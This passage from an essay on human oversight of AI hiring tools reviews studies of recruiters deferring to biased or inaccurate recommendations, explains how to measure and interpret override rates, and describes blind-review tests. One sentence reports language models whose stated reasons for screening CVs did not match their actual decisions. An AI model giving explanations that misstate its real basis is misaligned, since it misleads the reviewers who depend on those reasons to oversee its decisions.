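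These figures can differ a lot. Suppose the retailer's recruiter agrees with 90% of the software's rejections, so the override rate is 10%. The software changed few decisions if the recruiter would have rejected 85% of those applicants anyway, but many if the recruiter would have rejected only half of them.

### Racially biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI tool. The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes.

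In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. All the candidates had men's names, and the CVs signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage groups. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers used ratings from 40 other people to pick four of similar quality for each job.

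The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, the tool treated both groups equally, mildly favoured one, or recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The researchers based the strength of the milder bias on how three real language models ranked CVs. For some participants, they reversed the bias so that the tool favoured non-White candidates.

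The table shows how often the tool favoured White candidates and the estimated probability that participants chose two White candidates out of three. Annual pay was about $110,000 to $135,000 for the better-paid jobs and $30,000 to $35,000 for the lower-paid ones.

| Recommendations | Tool, better-paid jobs | Participants, better-paid jobs | Tool, lower-paid jobs | Participants, lower-paid jobs |
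| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Mildly favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Strongly favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Mildly favour non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Strongly favour non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the tool was strongly biased, they gave the favoured group the majority 85% to 91% of the time. When it was mildly biased, their choices were about as skewed as its recommendations, although some of the differences from unaided choices were not statistically significant.

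The figure of "up to 90%" comes from the strongly biased rounds and isn't the share of all recommendations that people accepted. The participants were not professional recruiters, although the headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, suggests they were.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the tool never meant accepting a worse one. The experiment therefore can't show how often people would follow a tool that recommended someone clearly weaker. Each participant also saw only one strongly biased round, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, even though the tool never recommended that person. Wilson and colleagues treated these choices as inattention and excluded those rounds.

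But near-ties between candidates are common in recruitment, and a tool that always favours the same group in them discriminates even if each choice looks defensible. A regulator who checked the retailer's files one by one might therefore miss the discrimination.

### Recruiters who knew how accurate their tool was

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answers were known. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

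Some recruiters had no tool, and the others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always. Recruiters with a tool were told its accuracy in their instructions and tried it on eight practice applications with feedback. The results below cover the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. They were calculated by adding Dell'Acqua's regression estimates to the averages for recruiters without a tool.

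| Tool's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost always right | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with a tool that was 75% accurate spent 50% longer on each application than those with no tool. Recruiters with an 85% accurate tool spent no extra time, although it was wrong about roughly one applicant in seven.

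Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a recruiter can either follow the tool, which takes no effort, or examine the application, which takes effort *C*. Examining it always reveals the right answer, and a right decision is worth 1, so the recruiter examines an application only if the chance that the tool is wrong is greater than *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the tool is wrong 25% of the time, the recruiter examines the applications and is always right. If the tool is wrong 15% of the time, the recruiter follows it and is right 85% of the time, so the better tool leads to worse decisions. Real recruiters make mistakes even when they look carefully, but Dell'Acqua argues that the same trade-off remains.

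The experiment supports the claim about effort much better than the claim about accuracy. The gap between 75% and 74% correct decisions could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker tool scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, but the statistical evidence for this difference is borderline (*p* of 0.05 to 0.06). Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker tool's benefit.

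Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a retelling of Dell'Acqua's experiment from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results, they did slightly better, though not significantly.

Recruiters who used the tool that was right 85% of the time were themselves right only 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. "Asleep at the wheel" describes the time they spent better than it describes their decisions, since they still rejected about a quarter of the recommendations.

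Dell'Acqua doesn't report how often recruiters followed wrong advice, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Per 1,000 recommendations from the 85% accurate tool, 150 were wrong, and recruiters followed 739 and made 744 correct decisions. If they followed *w* of the wrong recommendations, their correct decisions consisted of the 739 − *w* correct recommendations they followed and the 150 − *w* wrong ones they rejected. Since these add up to 744, *w* is about 73, or nearly half of the wrong recommendations. About 70% of the recruiters' overrides therefore rejected correct recommendations.

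The same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters followed its wrong recommendations only about 5% of the time. That is hard to believe, since they were right 72% of the time on their own, so one of the published averages may not mean quite what it seems to. I don't put much weight on the estimate of one half either.

### Professionals in Italy and Germany

A larger experiment with professionals found much less agreement with the AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 people who work in HR or banking to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and that they followed the advice in 55% of cases.

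If each decision had two possible outcomes, someone who never looked at the advice would agree with it about half the time. This may be why the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in its summary of the study that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The advice still had some effect, because the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

The two results on biased advice are compatible. In the Washington study, the candidates differed in little except the recommendation, whereas the European professionals may have relied more on their own preferences. Neither group filtered out discrimination. Overrides can even increase it, since a prejudiced recruiter who keeps overriding a fair system will have a high override rate and discriminate more than the software would have.

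The closest study from 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, uses records of real recruitment at the Danish job portal Jobindex instead of an experiment. Jobindex's recruiters can see a list of recommended candidates before they search a database of over 180,000 CVs. The study examines how fairly recruiters treat the recommended candidates and, separately, whom they then add by hand.

Recruiters at Jobindex decide for each job whether to consult the list, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seems. This makes the setting more realistic but weakens any conclusion about the recommendations' effects. If recruiters mostly consult the list for difficult jobs, the shortlists for those jobs may differ for reasons unrelated to the software.

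### Why freedom to disagree was not enough

The participants in the Washington study could pick any three candidates. Unlike the Polish counsellors, they had no manager to fear and did not have to justify their choices in writing. Dell'Acqua's recruiters earned more when they were right. Participants in both studies had more practical freedom than many employees, but many still followed poor recommendations.

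Authority makes it easier for a reviewer to disagree with a recommendation, but the reviewer also needs a reason to disagree, based on something other than the recommendation itself. Forming an independent opinion of the applicant takes effort, while the recommendation is already available. More time helps only if the reviewer uses it. The Washington participants had roughly a minute for each qualified candidate, four times as long as the retailer's recruiter spends.

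Seeing the recommendation first may also change how people read the rest of an application. Avery and colleagues found that recruiters who scored recorded interviews tended to give later answers scores similar to the first. They did not test whether an AI score has the same effect, but one shown above the CV plausibly could. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) point out in *Can AI Judge You?* that screening software can also influence which applications get attention before a person reviews anything.

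People may not notice this influence. Participants in the Washington study who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to choose a White majority for the better-paid jobs when the tool strongly favoured non-White candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when strong bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. These analyses were exploratory, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

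This is a problem for laws that depend on how much weight a recruiter gave the score, because recruiters' own accounts are weak evidence of how much it influenced them. A New York employer might honestly report that its recruiters treat the score as a minor factor, because that is what the recruiters believe.

Dell'Acqua's experiment also shows that a test of formal powers can miss large differences in how people review applications. Recruiters with the 75% and 85% accurate tools had the same task, the same authority and the same kind of applications, and all knew how accurate their tool was, but one group spent about 60% more time on each applicant than the other.

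### What made people check more

The clearest effect came from the tool's quality and what recruiters knew about it. Recruiters with a 75% accurate tool followed 53% of its recommendations, compared with 74% for those with an 85% accurate tool, and spent about 11 seconds longer on each application. Dell'Acqua suggests that employers may sometimes want a less accurate tool to keep people attentive. That seems a poor trade for applicants when the benefit to accuracy is so uncertain. An employer could instead keep the better tool and tell recruiters where it fails, for example with career changers. The extra effort also may not last. Although the whole job took only about an hour, recruiters with the 75% tool went from spending over 12 seconds more per application than those with no tool in the first half of the main task to under 8 seconds more in the second.

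Warnings about errors also seem to help. In *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment from the University of Graz, participants chose applicants using an AI dashboard. Those who were told that the system could make errors checked more of the information and thought their decisions were better. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not increase checking, possibly because such a reminder makes the decision feel more important without showing people where to look for a mistake. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and more conscientious participants may have done both.

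The same paper reviews older research from other fields. In process control, people who experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. In a flight simulator, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The finding about crews is a reason to doubt that Uber's requirement for two reviewers to agree would protect a driver if both reviewers saw the same fraud signal first.

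Explanations have worked less well. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports personnel selection experiments in which people failed to dismiss incorrect advice, and making the system's predictions more explainable did not reduce this failure. Explanations may also be misleading. Roy and colleagues tested four language models on 210 CVs and found that the models' decisions often did not match their stated reasons. A recruiter who checks only whether the stated reason sounds sensible could therefore approve a decision that was made on a different basis.

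Making corrections easier is probably a cheaper way to improve human review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The task was not hiring, but the finding fits the Polish job centres, where staff had to give a written reason only when they disagreed with the system.

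Participants in the Washington study also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link two ideas, in this case race and social status. Employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates, rather than afterwards, were about 13% more likely to prefer Black or Hispanic candidates for the better-paid jobs. Their preference for Asian candidates for the lower-paid jobs fell by 12.6%.

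Wilson and colleagues present this as greater resilience to biased AI, which goes further than their results. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The test also shifted choices away from stereotypes, which isn't the same as making people less likely to follow the tool. If a tool favours Black candidates for management jobs, the same shift would bring people closer to its recommendations. Neither participants' test scores nor their hiring experience helped predict their choices.

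### From short experiments to real recruitment

People who do a paid online task have little reason to read every CV closely, so these experiments may overstate deference to the recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this concern. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that found none, experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Three of the nine also used experts and realistic tasks, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

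However, professional experience does not fully protect against deference. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI tended to accept its inconsistent recommendations. A recruiter with 740 applications and a deadline may also be less careful than a participant with only four rounds to complete. The rate of deference in a real company could therefore be higher or lower than in these experiments.

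Nobody in the Washington study gained or lost a job. Dell'Acqua's recruiters believed they were working for a real client, but they worked for an hour and would never meet the people they chose. Neither experiment can show what happens after a recruiter has used the same software for a year and seen some of its choices succeed or fail.

Researchers can run such tests on real decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) randomly varied which of two plausible algorithmic scores college admissions officers saw for the same applicant. In August 2026, Ali et al. registered a randomised hiring experiment, *AI Integration in Hiring*, in which an AI tool assesses some applicants' CVs before recruiters make the final review. It is designed to measure whether the tool changes whom recruiters select and how good those employees turn out to be.

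## Counting overrides in a hiring process

Unlike researchers running an experiment, employers usually don't know which of the software's recommendations are wrong. They can still count how often their recruiters depart from those recommendations, and data protection authorities have begun to recommend doing so. The main difficulty is deciding what to count.

### The Dutch guidance on human intervention

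Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is the Dutch data protection authority's (AP) draft guidance, released for consultation in March 2025. The AP published the final version that July. The guidance applies to every sector, and the press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), gives the review of online job applications as an example.

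The guidance has four parts. In the part on people, the AP wants reviewers to weigh facts that the algorithm lacks. In the draft's example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and the reviewer quickly notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. The part on technology and design covers how a screen can influence a reviewer. For example, showing a risk score in red can suggest fraud where there is none. The process part covers the timing of the review and the reviewers' workload, authority and support. The governance part covers written policy, training, testing and monitoring.

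On authority, the AP says reviewers should have the formal power to overrule the algorithm and use it when necessary. The draft also describes what may stop them. In one example, a manager sees immediately that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system. Other reviewers work in a strict hierarchy or expect harsh punishment for mistakes. The AP suggests asking how often reviewers overrule the algorithm, how easy it is for them and whether they suffer for it.

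Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version of the guidance as requiring "genuine authority to override decisions" and monitoring through metrics that include override rates. "Requiring" is probably too strong, since the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) presents the guidance as practical help. The AP's summary of consultation responses, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), reports that several organisations wanted to know the guidance's legal status.

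The draft calls monitoring how often a reviewer rejects the algorithm's outcome a simple method, and treats the result as "a starting point for further investigation". It mentions changes from yes to no and from no to yes. An employer should count these separately.

An organisation that doesn't measure human intervention may know only that a person takes part. In August 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), wrote to the Dutch tax administration about more than 100 tools that select tax returns and taxpayers for extra attention. According to the AP's *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the tax administration reported human intervention for over three quarters of them. The AP told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful, which in the AP's words means that a person's assessment, not the computer's, determines the consequences.

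### One hiring round

Suppose a parcel company receives 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs. Its tool recommends rejecting 1,600 applicants and inviting 400 to a telephone interview. Four recruiters review the recommendations. They invite 16 of the applicants the tool recommended rejecting and reject 120 of those it recommended inviting.

| Tool's recommendation | Recruiters reject | Recruiters invite | Total | Override rate |
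| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reject | 1,584 | 16 | 1,600 | 1% |
| Invite | 120 | 280 | 400 | 30% |
| All | 1,704 | 296 | 2,000 | 6.8% |

The company can truthfully report that its recruiters overrode the tool 136 times, or in 6.8% of cases. But when the tool recommended rejecting an applicant, the recruiters did so 99% of the time. They were much more willing to reject applicants the tool recommended than to accept those it recommended rejecting. The 1% of recommended rejections that they overrode, rather than the overall 6.8%, is the closest equivalent to the lending pattern in the SCHUFA case.

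The two percentages in the last column, 1% and 30%, are the directional override rates. The overall rate is their average, weighted by how often the tool makes each recommendation: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. If the tool had recommended 1,000 rejections and 1,000 invitations, and the recruiters had overridden each type at the same rate as before, the overall rate would have been 15.5%. A difference in overall rates between two jobs may therefore reflect how strict the tool is rather than how carefully the recruiters review its recommendations.

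The 30% is also weaker evidence of independent judgement than it looks. If the company had time for only 296 interviews, the recruiters had to turn away at least 104 of the 400 candidates the tool recommended, whatever they thought of them. Beyond those 104, they made 16 swaps, each replacing a recommended candidate with one the tool had not recommended. They may have chosen the 104 carefully, or cut everyone with the lowest scores. An employer should record how many interview slots were available, so that a shortage of slots is not mistaken for independent judgement.

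### What to record

For each recommendation, the company needs to log:

- the recommendation as the reviewer saw it, including any score, the cut-off and the software version
- the time at which it appeared on the reviewer's screen
- the final decision and the time of that decision
- the reviewer
- the reason for the decision

The company should save the recommendation when the software displays it, because running the software again later may give a different result. The campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently across attempts (*Humanless Resources*, July 2026). If a recruiter rejected someone who scored 58, below the cut-off, and the software later gives the same CV a 63, above it, a log reconstructed from the new score would include an override that never happened.

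The tool's first recommendation matters most when the reviewer can correct the data. Suppose the tool misses an applicant's forklift certificate and recommends rejection. The recruiter adds the certificate, the tool then recommends an interview, and the recruiter agrees. A log of only the last recommendation would show agreement, although the recruiter changed the outcome. Comparing the final decision with the first recommendation would reveal this change, but not hidden overrides like those in the Polish job centres.

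Both times are necessary because the gap between them is the longest the recruiter can have spent considering the recommendation. If the median gap is six seconds for the 1,584 approved rejections and four minutes for the 16 overrides, the recruiters probably read the applications only when something had already caught their attention. A long gap is weaker evidence, since a recruiter may leave a file open while doing something else. A recruiter may also have read the CV before the score appeared, so it helps to log when they opened the application as well.

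The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lets EU institutions assess their own oversight. It includes override frequency as a possible performance indicator and recommends recording and analysing every override. A log of overrides alone would be inadequate for the parcel company because it would contain 136 cases but no information about the 1,864 approvals.

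The EDPS also recommends auditing a sample of all decision logs, for instance 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. A sample is useful for checking what recruiters read and whether their reasons make sense, but rare overrides should be counted from the full log. A random tenth of the 1,600 recommended rejections would contain an average of 1.6 of the 16 overrides, and would have an 18% chance of containing none.

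Monitoring overrides can itself change how often they happen. The AP warns that monitoring may have a chilling effect, making reviewers less inclined to question the algorithm, and adds that the way an organisation conducts and explains it can help prevent this. The parcel company could tell recruiters that nobody has an override target, and keep individual rates away from the managers who set bonuses. Asking for reasons for approvals as well as overrides would also help, but writing 2,000 reasons takes time, and recruiters may start pasting in the same sentence. Asking for a reason for every override and for a random sample of approvals, which the software picks only after the recruiter has decided, would take less time and make pasting less likely.

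Employers in the EU may have to produce such records fairly soon. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) announced its chosen topic for coordinated enforcement in 2027. *Actualité du CEPD*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL, identifies the topic as recruitment with AI.

### Scores and rankings without an explicit recommendation

Many tools produce a score or a ranking and leave the recruiter to draw the conclusion. To count overrides, the employer then has to define which scores or ranks count as a recommendation, and should do so before the hiring round starts. Otherwise it can choose the definition that gives the most flattering override rate.

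If staff use a cut-off in practice, it works as a recommendation, even if the vendor describes the score as merely informative. When recruiters normally invite applicants who score 60 or more, a score of 58 is in effect a recommendation to reject. The employer should also record how far each score is from the cut-off. If 100 of the 1,600 applicants below the cut-off scored between 55 and 59, and all 16 overrides came from this group, the override rate is 16% just below the cut-off and zero for the other 1,500. That might be sensible, because a second opinion should matter most in close cases, but it might also mean that nobody read any application with a score below 55.

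When a tool ranks candidates, the natural way to define an override is by the number of places available. If the company can interview 296 people, the tool has implicitly recommended the top 296, and choosing anyone ranked lower is an override. Overrides come in pairs, because each such choice also leaves out someone in the top 296, which is a second override.

This definition changes the count for the parcel company. Suppose its tool had ranked all 2,000 applicants and the 400 favourites were the first 400. If the recruiters dropped mainly people near the bottom of those 400, their choices could differ from the top 296 by as few as 16 pairs, or 32 overrides (1.6%). If they kept all 104 people ranked from 297 to 400, they passed over 120 of the top 296, for a total of 240 overrides (12%). Both outcomes are consistent with the 136 overrides in the original table, so an employer that publishes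 a rate should also publish its definition.

Counting pairs ignores how far apart two people were in the ranking. Choosing number 297 over number 296 counts as much as choosing number 1,900 over number 1. An employer could add the average difference in rank, or use a measure like the exception rate from the job-test study.

Some tools write only a short profile of the applicant. The AP suggests sometimes describing a specific risk instead of giving a score, so that reviewers have to think. Someone who does not know the final decisions could label each profile as favourable, unfavourable or neither. The employer would calculate the override rates from the favourable and unfavourable profiles and report how many were neither. If most were neither, the employer would learn very little about that tool from an override rate and would do better to look at what the recruiters read.

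### Whom to include in the denominator

The override rate excludes applicants whom the software removed before any recruiter was involved. This exclusion is correct for judging reviewers but misleading for judging the whole process.

Suppose the parcel company saves time by letting the tool automatically reject the 1,200 people with the lowest scores, and sends recruiters only the other 400 recommended rejections. If the recruiters overturn the same 16 rejections as before, all from those 400, the override rate for unfavourable recommendations rises from 1% to 4%. Yet the recruiters' decisions are unchanged, and 1,200 people have lost any chance of a review. An employer could improve its override rate every year this way while automating more of its rejections.

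The remedy is to report coverage beside the override rate. In this version, a person reviewed 400 of the 1,600 recommended rejections, so coverage is 25%. The other 1,200 have no override rate because nobody reviewed them. Fully automated rejections are probably common, judging by the survey of HR staff that the ICO cited.

The override rate also depends on what counts as "reviewed". In the original round, all 1,600 recommended rejections appeared on a recruiter's screen, but suppose the log shows that recruiters opened only 200 of the applications. The 16 overrides are 1% of the 1,600 but 8% of the 200. The 8% rate suggests that recruiters judged for themselves when they opened an application. But they never opened the other 1,400, so those candidates are in the same position as the ICO's red candidates. The company should report both rates, and use the one based on all 1,600 for any claim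 about how it treated people the tool wanted to reject.

One person who applies for three jobs may receive three recommendations, and each counts separately. Applicants who withdraw before the decision should be excluded from both the numerator and the denominator of the override rate. If a recruiter asks an applicant for more information, the case is pending until the final decision. Before dropping long-pending cases, employers should check whether most involve applicants the tool recommended rejecting.

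The employer can learn something about the people it automatically filtered out by sending some of them to a recruiter. The AP's draft suggests mixing randomly chosen people the algorithm did not select into the cases reviewers see. If the employer sent a random 100 of the 1,200 to its recruiters and they invited five, it could estimate that they would have invited about 60 of the whole group. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 135, but even 20 would be more than the 16 people the recruiters rescued.

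### Breakdowns by stage, reviewer and applicant group

A hiring process with several stages needs a pair of directional override rates for each stage. The log should also track what happens at later stages to candidates whom recruiters rescued from rejection. Suppose the parcel company also uses software to score telephone interviews, and the interview score includes the earlier application score. If 15 of the 16 rescued candidates are rejected at the interview stage because of that earlier score, the recruiters had little power beyond postponing rejections.

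Rates for individual recruiters can differ widely from the average. Suppose each of the four recruiters handled 400 recommended rejections, and one made 13 of the 16 overrides while the others made one each. The first recruiter's override rate is 3.25%, and each of the others' is 0.25%. Three quarters of the applicants the tool recommended rejecting therefore had a recruiter who almost never disagreed with it. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split, but there may be an innocent explanation. Perhaps the first recruiter handled applications from career changers, whom the tool scores badly. The comparison is much fairer if the company assigns applications to recruiters at random, which takes little effort.

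An employer should compare applicant groups separately for each direction of override. Suppose the 1,600 included 800 men and 800 women, and the recruiters rescued 12 men and 4 women. Men were three times as likely to benefit from an override. If this continued, it would be serious, because the recruiters would be adding a bias that the tool's own audit could not detect. But with only 16 overrides, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if recruiters treated both groups alike. The company should combine several rounds before drawing a conclusion, and can read the 16 files in the meantime.

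Many employers do not know applicants' ethnicity, so they may be able to compare groups by age or sex but not by ethnicity, which might be the most important difference.

### Agreement beyond chance

The recruiters and the tool agreed on 1,864 of 2,000 applicants, or 93.2%. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance because both rejected most applicants. If the recruiters had chosen their 296 applicants at random, they would still have agreed with the tool on about 71% of the 2,000.

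Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two assessors achieved:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The tool rejected 80% and the recruiters 85.2%, so the expected agreement on rejections is 0.8 × 0.852 = 0.6816. For invitations it is 0.2 × 0.148 = 0.0296. The sum is *p*ₑ = 0.7112, and kappa is (0.932 − 0.7112) ÷ (1 − 0.7112), or about 0.76. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance.

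Researchers often use kappa to check whether two doctors reading the same scans reach the same diagnosis. A high value is good news there because the doctors worked separately. But the recruiters saw the tool's recommendation first, so a high value may partly reflect copying. Kappa corrects only for agreement that arises because both sides reject many people.

Two companies with very different review processes can have a similar kappa. In the first, a fifth of applicants are suitable, and the tool and the recruiters each judge 96% of applicants correctly without seeing the other's result. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the recruiters' mistakes, kappa is about 0.78. In the second, the recruiters accept all the tool's recommendations, then add 16 names at random and remove 120 to fit the interview schedule. Kappa is 0.76, as in the table.

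Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the overrides. It would still be 0.76 if the recruiters had overturned 76 recommended rejections and rejected 76 people the tool recommended, although that would be nearly five times as many overturned rejections. Kappa is also uninformative for the 1,600 recommended rejections alone. Because the tool gave them all the same label, the expected agreement equals the observed agreement and kappa is zero, even though the recruiters followed the tool 99% of the time. An employer that reports kappa should include the full table next to it.

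### How uncertain the rates are

The 1% describes this round exactly if the log is complete. It is an estimate when the company uses it to describe how its recruiters generally behave, or when an inspector has seen only some of the files.

Suppose an inspector draws 300 recommended rejections at random and finds no overrides. The recruiters may still override occasionally. If their true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no overrides in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%. When no overrides are found, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this limit. For a small employer with 30 reviewed rejections and no overrides, the limit is about 10%, so those cases are very weak evidence of how often its recruiter overrides recommendations.

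For the parcel company, 16 overrides in 1,600 cases give a 95% range of roughly 0.6% to 1.6%, and 120 in 400 give roughly 26% to 35%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance variation in small samples doesn't explain the difference between the two directions.

All these calculations treat each decision as a separate piece of evidence, but one recruiter's decisions resemble each other. Someone who believes that management dislikes overrides will approve the 300th recommendation for the same reason as the first. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by

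1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases per reviewer and *ρ* is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between reviewers. If three recruiters handled 100 cases each and *ρ* is 0.05, the divisor is 5.95. The 300 cases then carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 6%. This is only a rough guide, since nobody can estimate *ρ* well from three people and no overrides. If a single recruiter handled all 300, the result says something about that person and nothing about a colleague. Adding another 300 of the same recruiter's decisions would not help with that, whereas 50 decisions from each of six colleagues would.

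### Patterns that deserve a closer look

The contrast between 1% and 30% in the parcel company's round is an obvious reason for an inquiry. Other reasons would be a directional rate close to zero over hundreds of cases, large differences between recruiters with similar caseloads, or overrides that mostly help one group. A rate close to zero is a stronger reason if the recruiters approved each recommendation in seconds or the employer already knows that the tool makes mistakes with certain applicants. A sudden fall in the rate after a new software version may mean that the tool has improved, but a fall the week after a manager complains about inconsistent hiring probably means that recruiters feel pressure to follow the tool.

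A high override rate can also indicate a problem. The EDPS considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly unfit for use until the organisation has fixed it. If the recruiters had overturned 30% of the recommended rejections as well, this would show that they had authority, but the company would have to question whether the tool was worth paying for. The recruiters might also be wrong to overturn so many recommendations. The AP's draft also warns of algorithmic aversion, where people put too little trust in an algorithm even when it is known to be more accurate than they are.

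An inquiry should begin with the files. Someone who did not make the original decisions could read 50 approved rejections with scores far below the cut-off, 50 with scores close to it, and all 16 overrides, and then ask the recruiters what they had looked at. The recruiters might explain that most of the 1,600 candidates lacked a permit the job requires, which would make a 1% override rate reasonable.

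A legal minimum override rate would not replace this work. With a threshold of 5%, the parcel company would pass on its overall rate but fail on its recommended rejections. A separate threshold for each direction would be harder to evade, but it would have the same weakness as the statistical test that Todolí Signes proposed, because the right figure depends on how often the tool is wrong. The recruiters' 1% could mean that they found all 16 of the tool's wrong rejections, or that they missed at least 144 out of 160. The log would be identical in both cases, because it records the recruiters' decisions but not who should have got an interview.

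## Testing whether agreement reflects independent judgment

The parcel company's recruiters overrode 1% of the tool's 1,600 recommended rejections. That rate depends on three quantities missing from the log: how often the tool is wrong (*e*), how often recruiters override a wrong recommendation (the catch rate, *h*), and how often they override a right one (the false-alarm rate, *f*).

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

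Recruiters can override 1% of a tool's rejections because they are thorough and the tool is good, because they miss most of a poor tool's mistakes, or because they never read the applications and invite one rejected applicant in a hundred at random.

An employer can't solve for all three unknowns from one equation, but it can get evidence about them by changing what recruiters see or by comparing applicants whom the tool treated differently for almost no reason. Most of the methods come from research on how people use AI advice and detect faulty outputs.

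### Blind review

In the next round, which has the same numbers, the company hides the score and recommendation for 200 randomly chosen recommended rejections and for 50 recommended invitations. If it hid only rejections, recruiters who knew this would not be judging blind. The recruiters invite 24 of the 200 (12%), compared with 1% when they can see the score. The 95% range for the 12% is about 8% to 17%, so chance does not explain the gap.

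*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to estimate how often people accept advice. It divides the actual change by the potential for change, which is the share of people who disagree with the advice without having seen it. Here the potential is 12 points and the actual change is 12 − 1 = 11 points, which gives 92%. Recruiters who would otherwise have invited someone apparently followed the tool's advice about nine times out of ten.

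This rules out the most reassuring explanation of the 1%, that recruiters judge every application independently and happen to agree with the tool. Recruiters may still have been right to defer, since it can be sensible to drop a weak hunch in an applicant's favour if the tool is usually right.

The gap also includes the effects of anything else that differed between the two conditions. If recruiters spent four minutes on each blind application and six seconds on each of the others, some of the gap comes from reading time rather than from the score. Recruiters may also be more generous when nobody reminds them that interview slots are limited. The company should therefore keep the deadline and the number of slots the same in both conditions.

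In a more informative version of the test, the recruiter records a first decision, sees the score, and then makes a final decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes this sequence as a classic framework, the judge-advisor system. For example, recruiters might keep 9 of their 24 invitations after seeing the score, and a panel that never sees the scores might later find that 14 of the 24 deserved an interview. The names in the table come from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

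| First decision | Tool | Final decision | Name | Applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Recruiter keeps it | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Recruiter switches | Over-reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Recruiter switches | Correct AI reliance | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Recruiter keeps it | Incorrect self-reliance | 1 |

The four counts exclude the other 176 applicants because nobody can infer reliance when the first decision already matches the advice. The company should publish these counts instead of a single score for "appropriate reliance" because researchers have not agreed on how to calculate one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) shows that one scheme classifies a switch from a wrong decision to right advice as "correct AI reliance", while another classifies it as "beneficial over-reliance".

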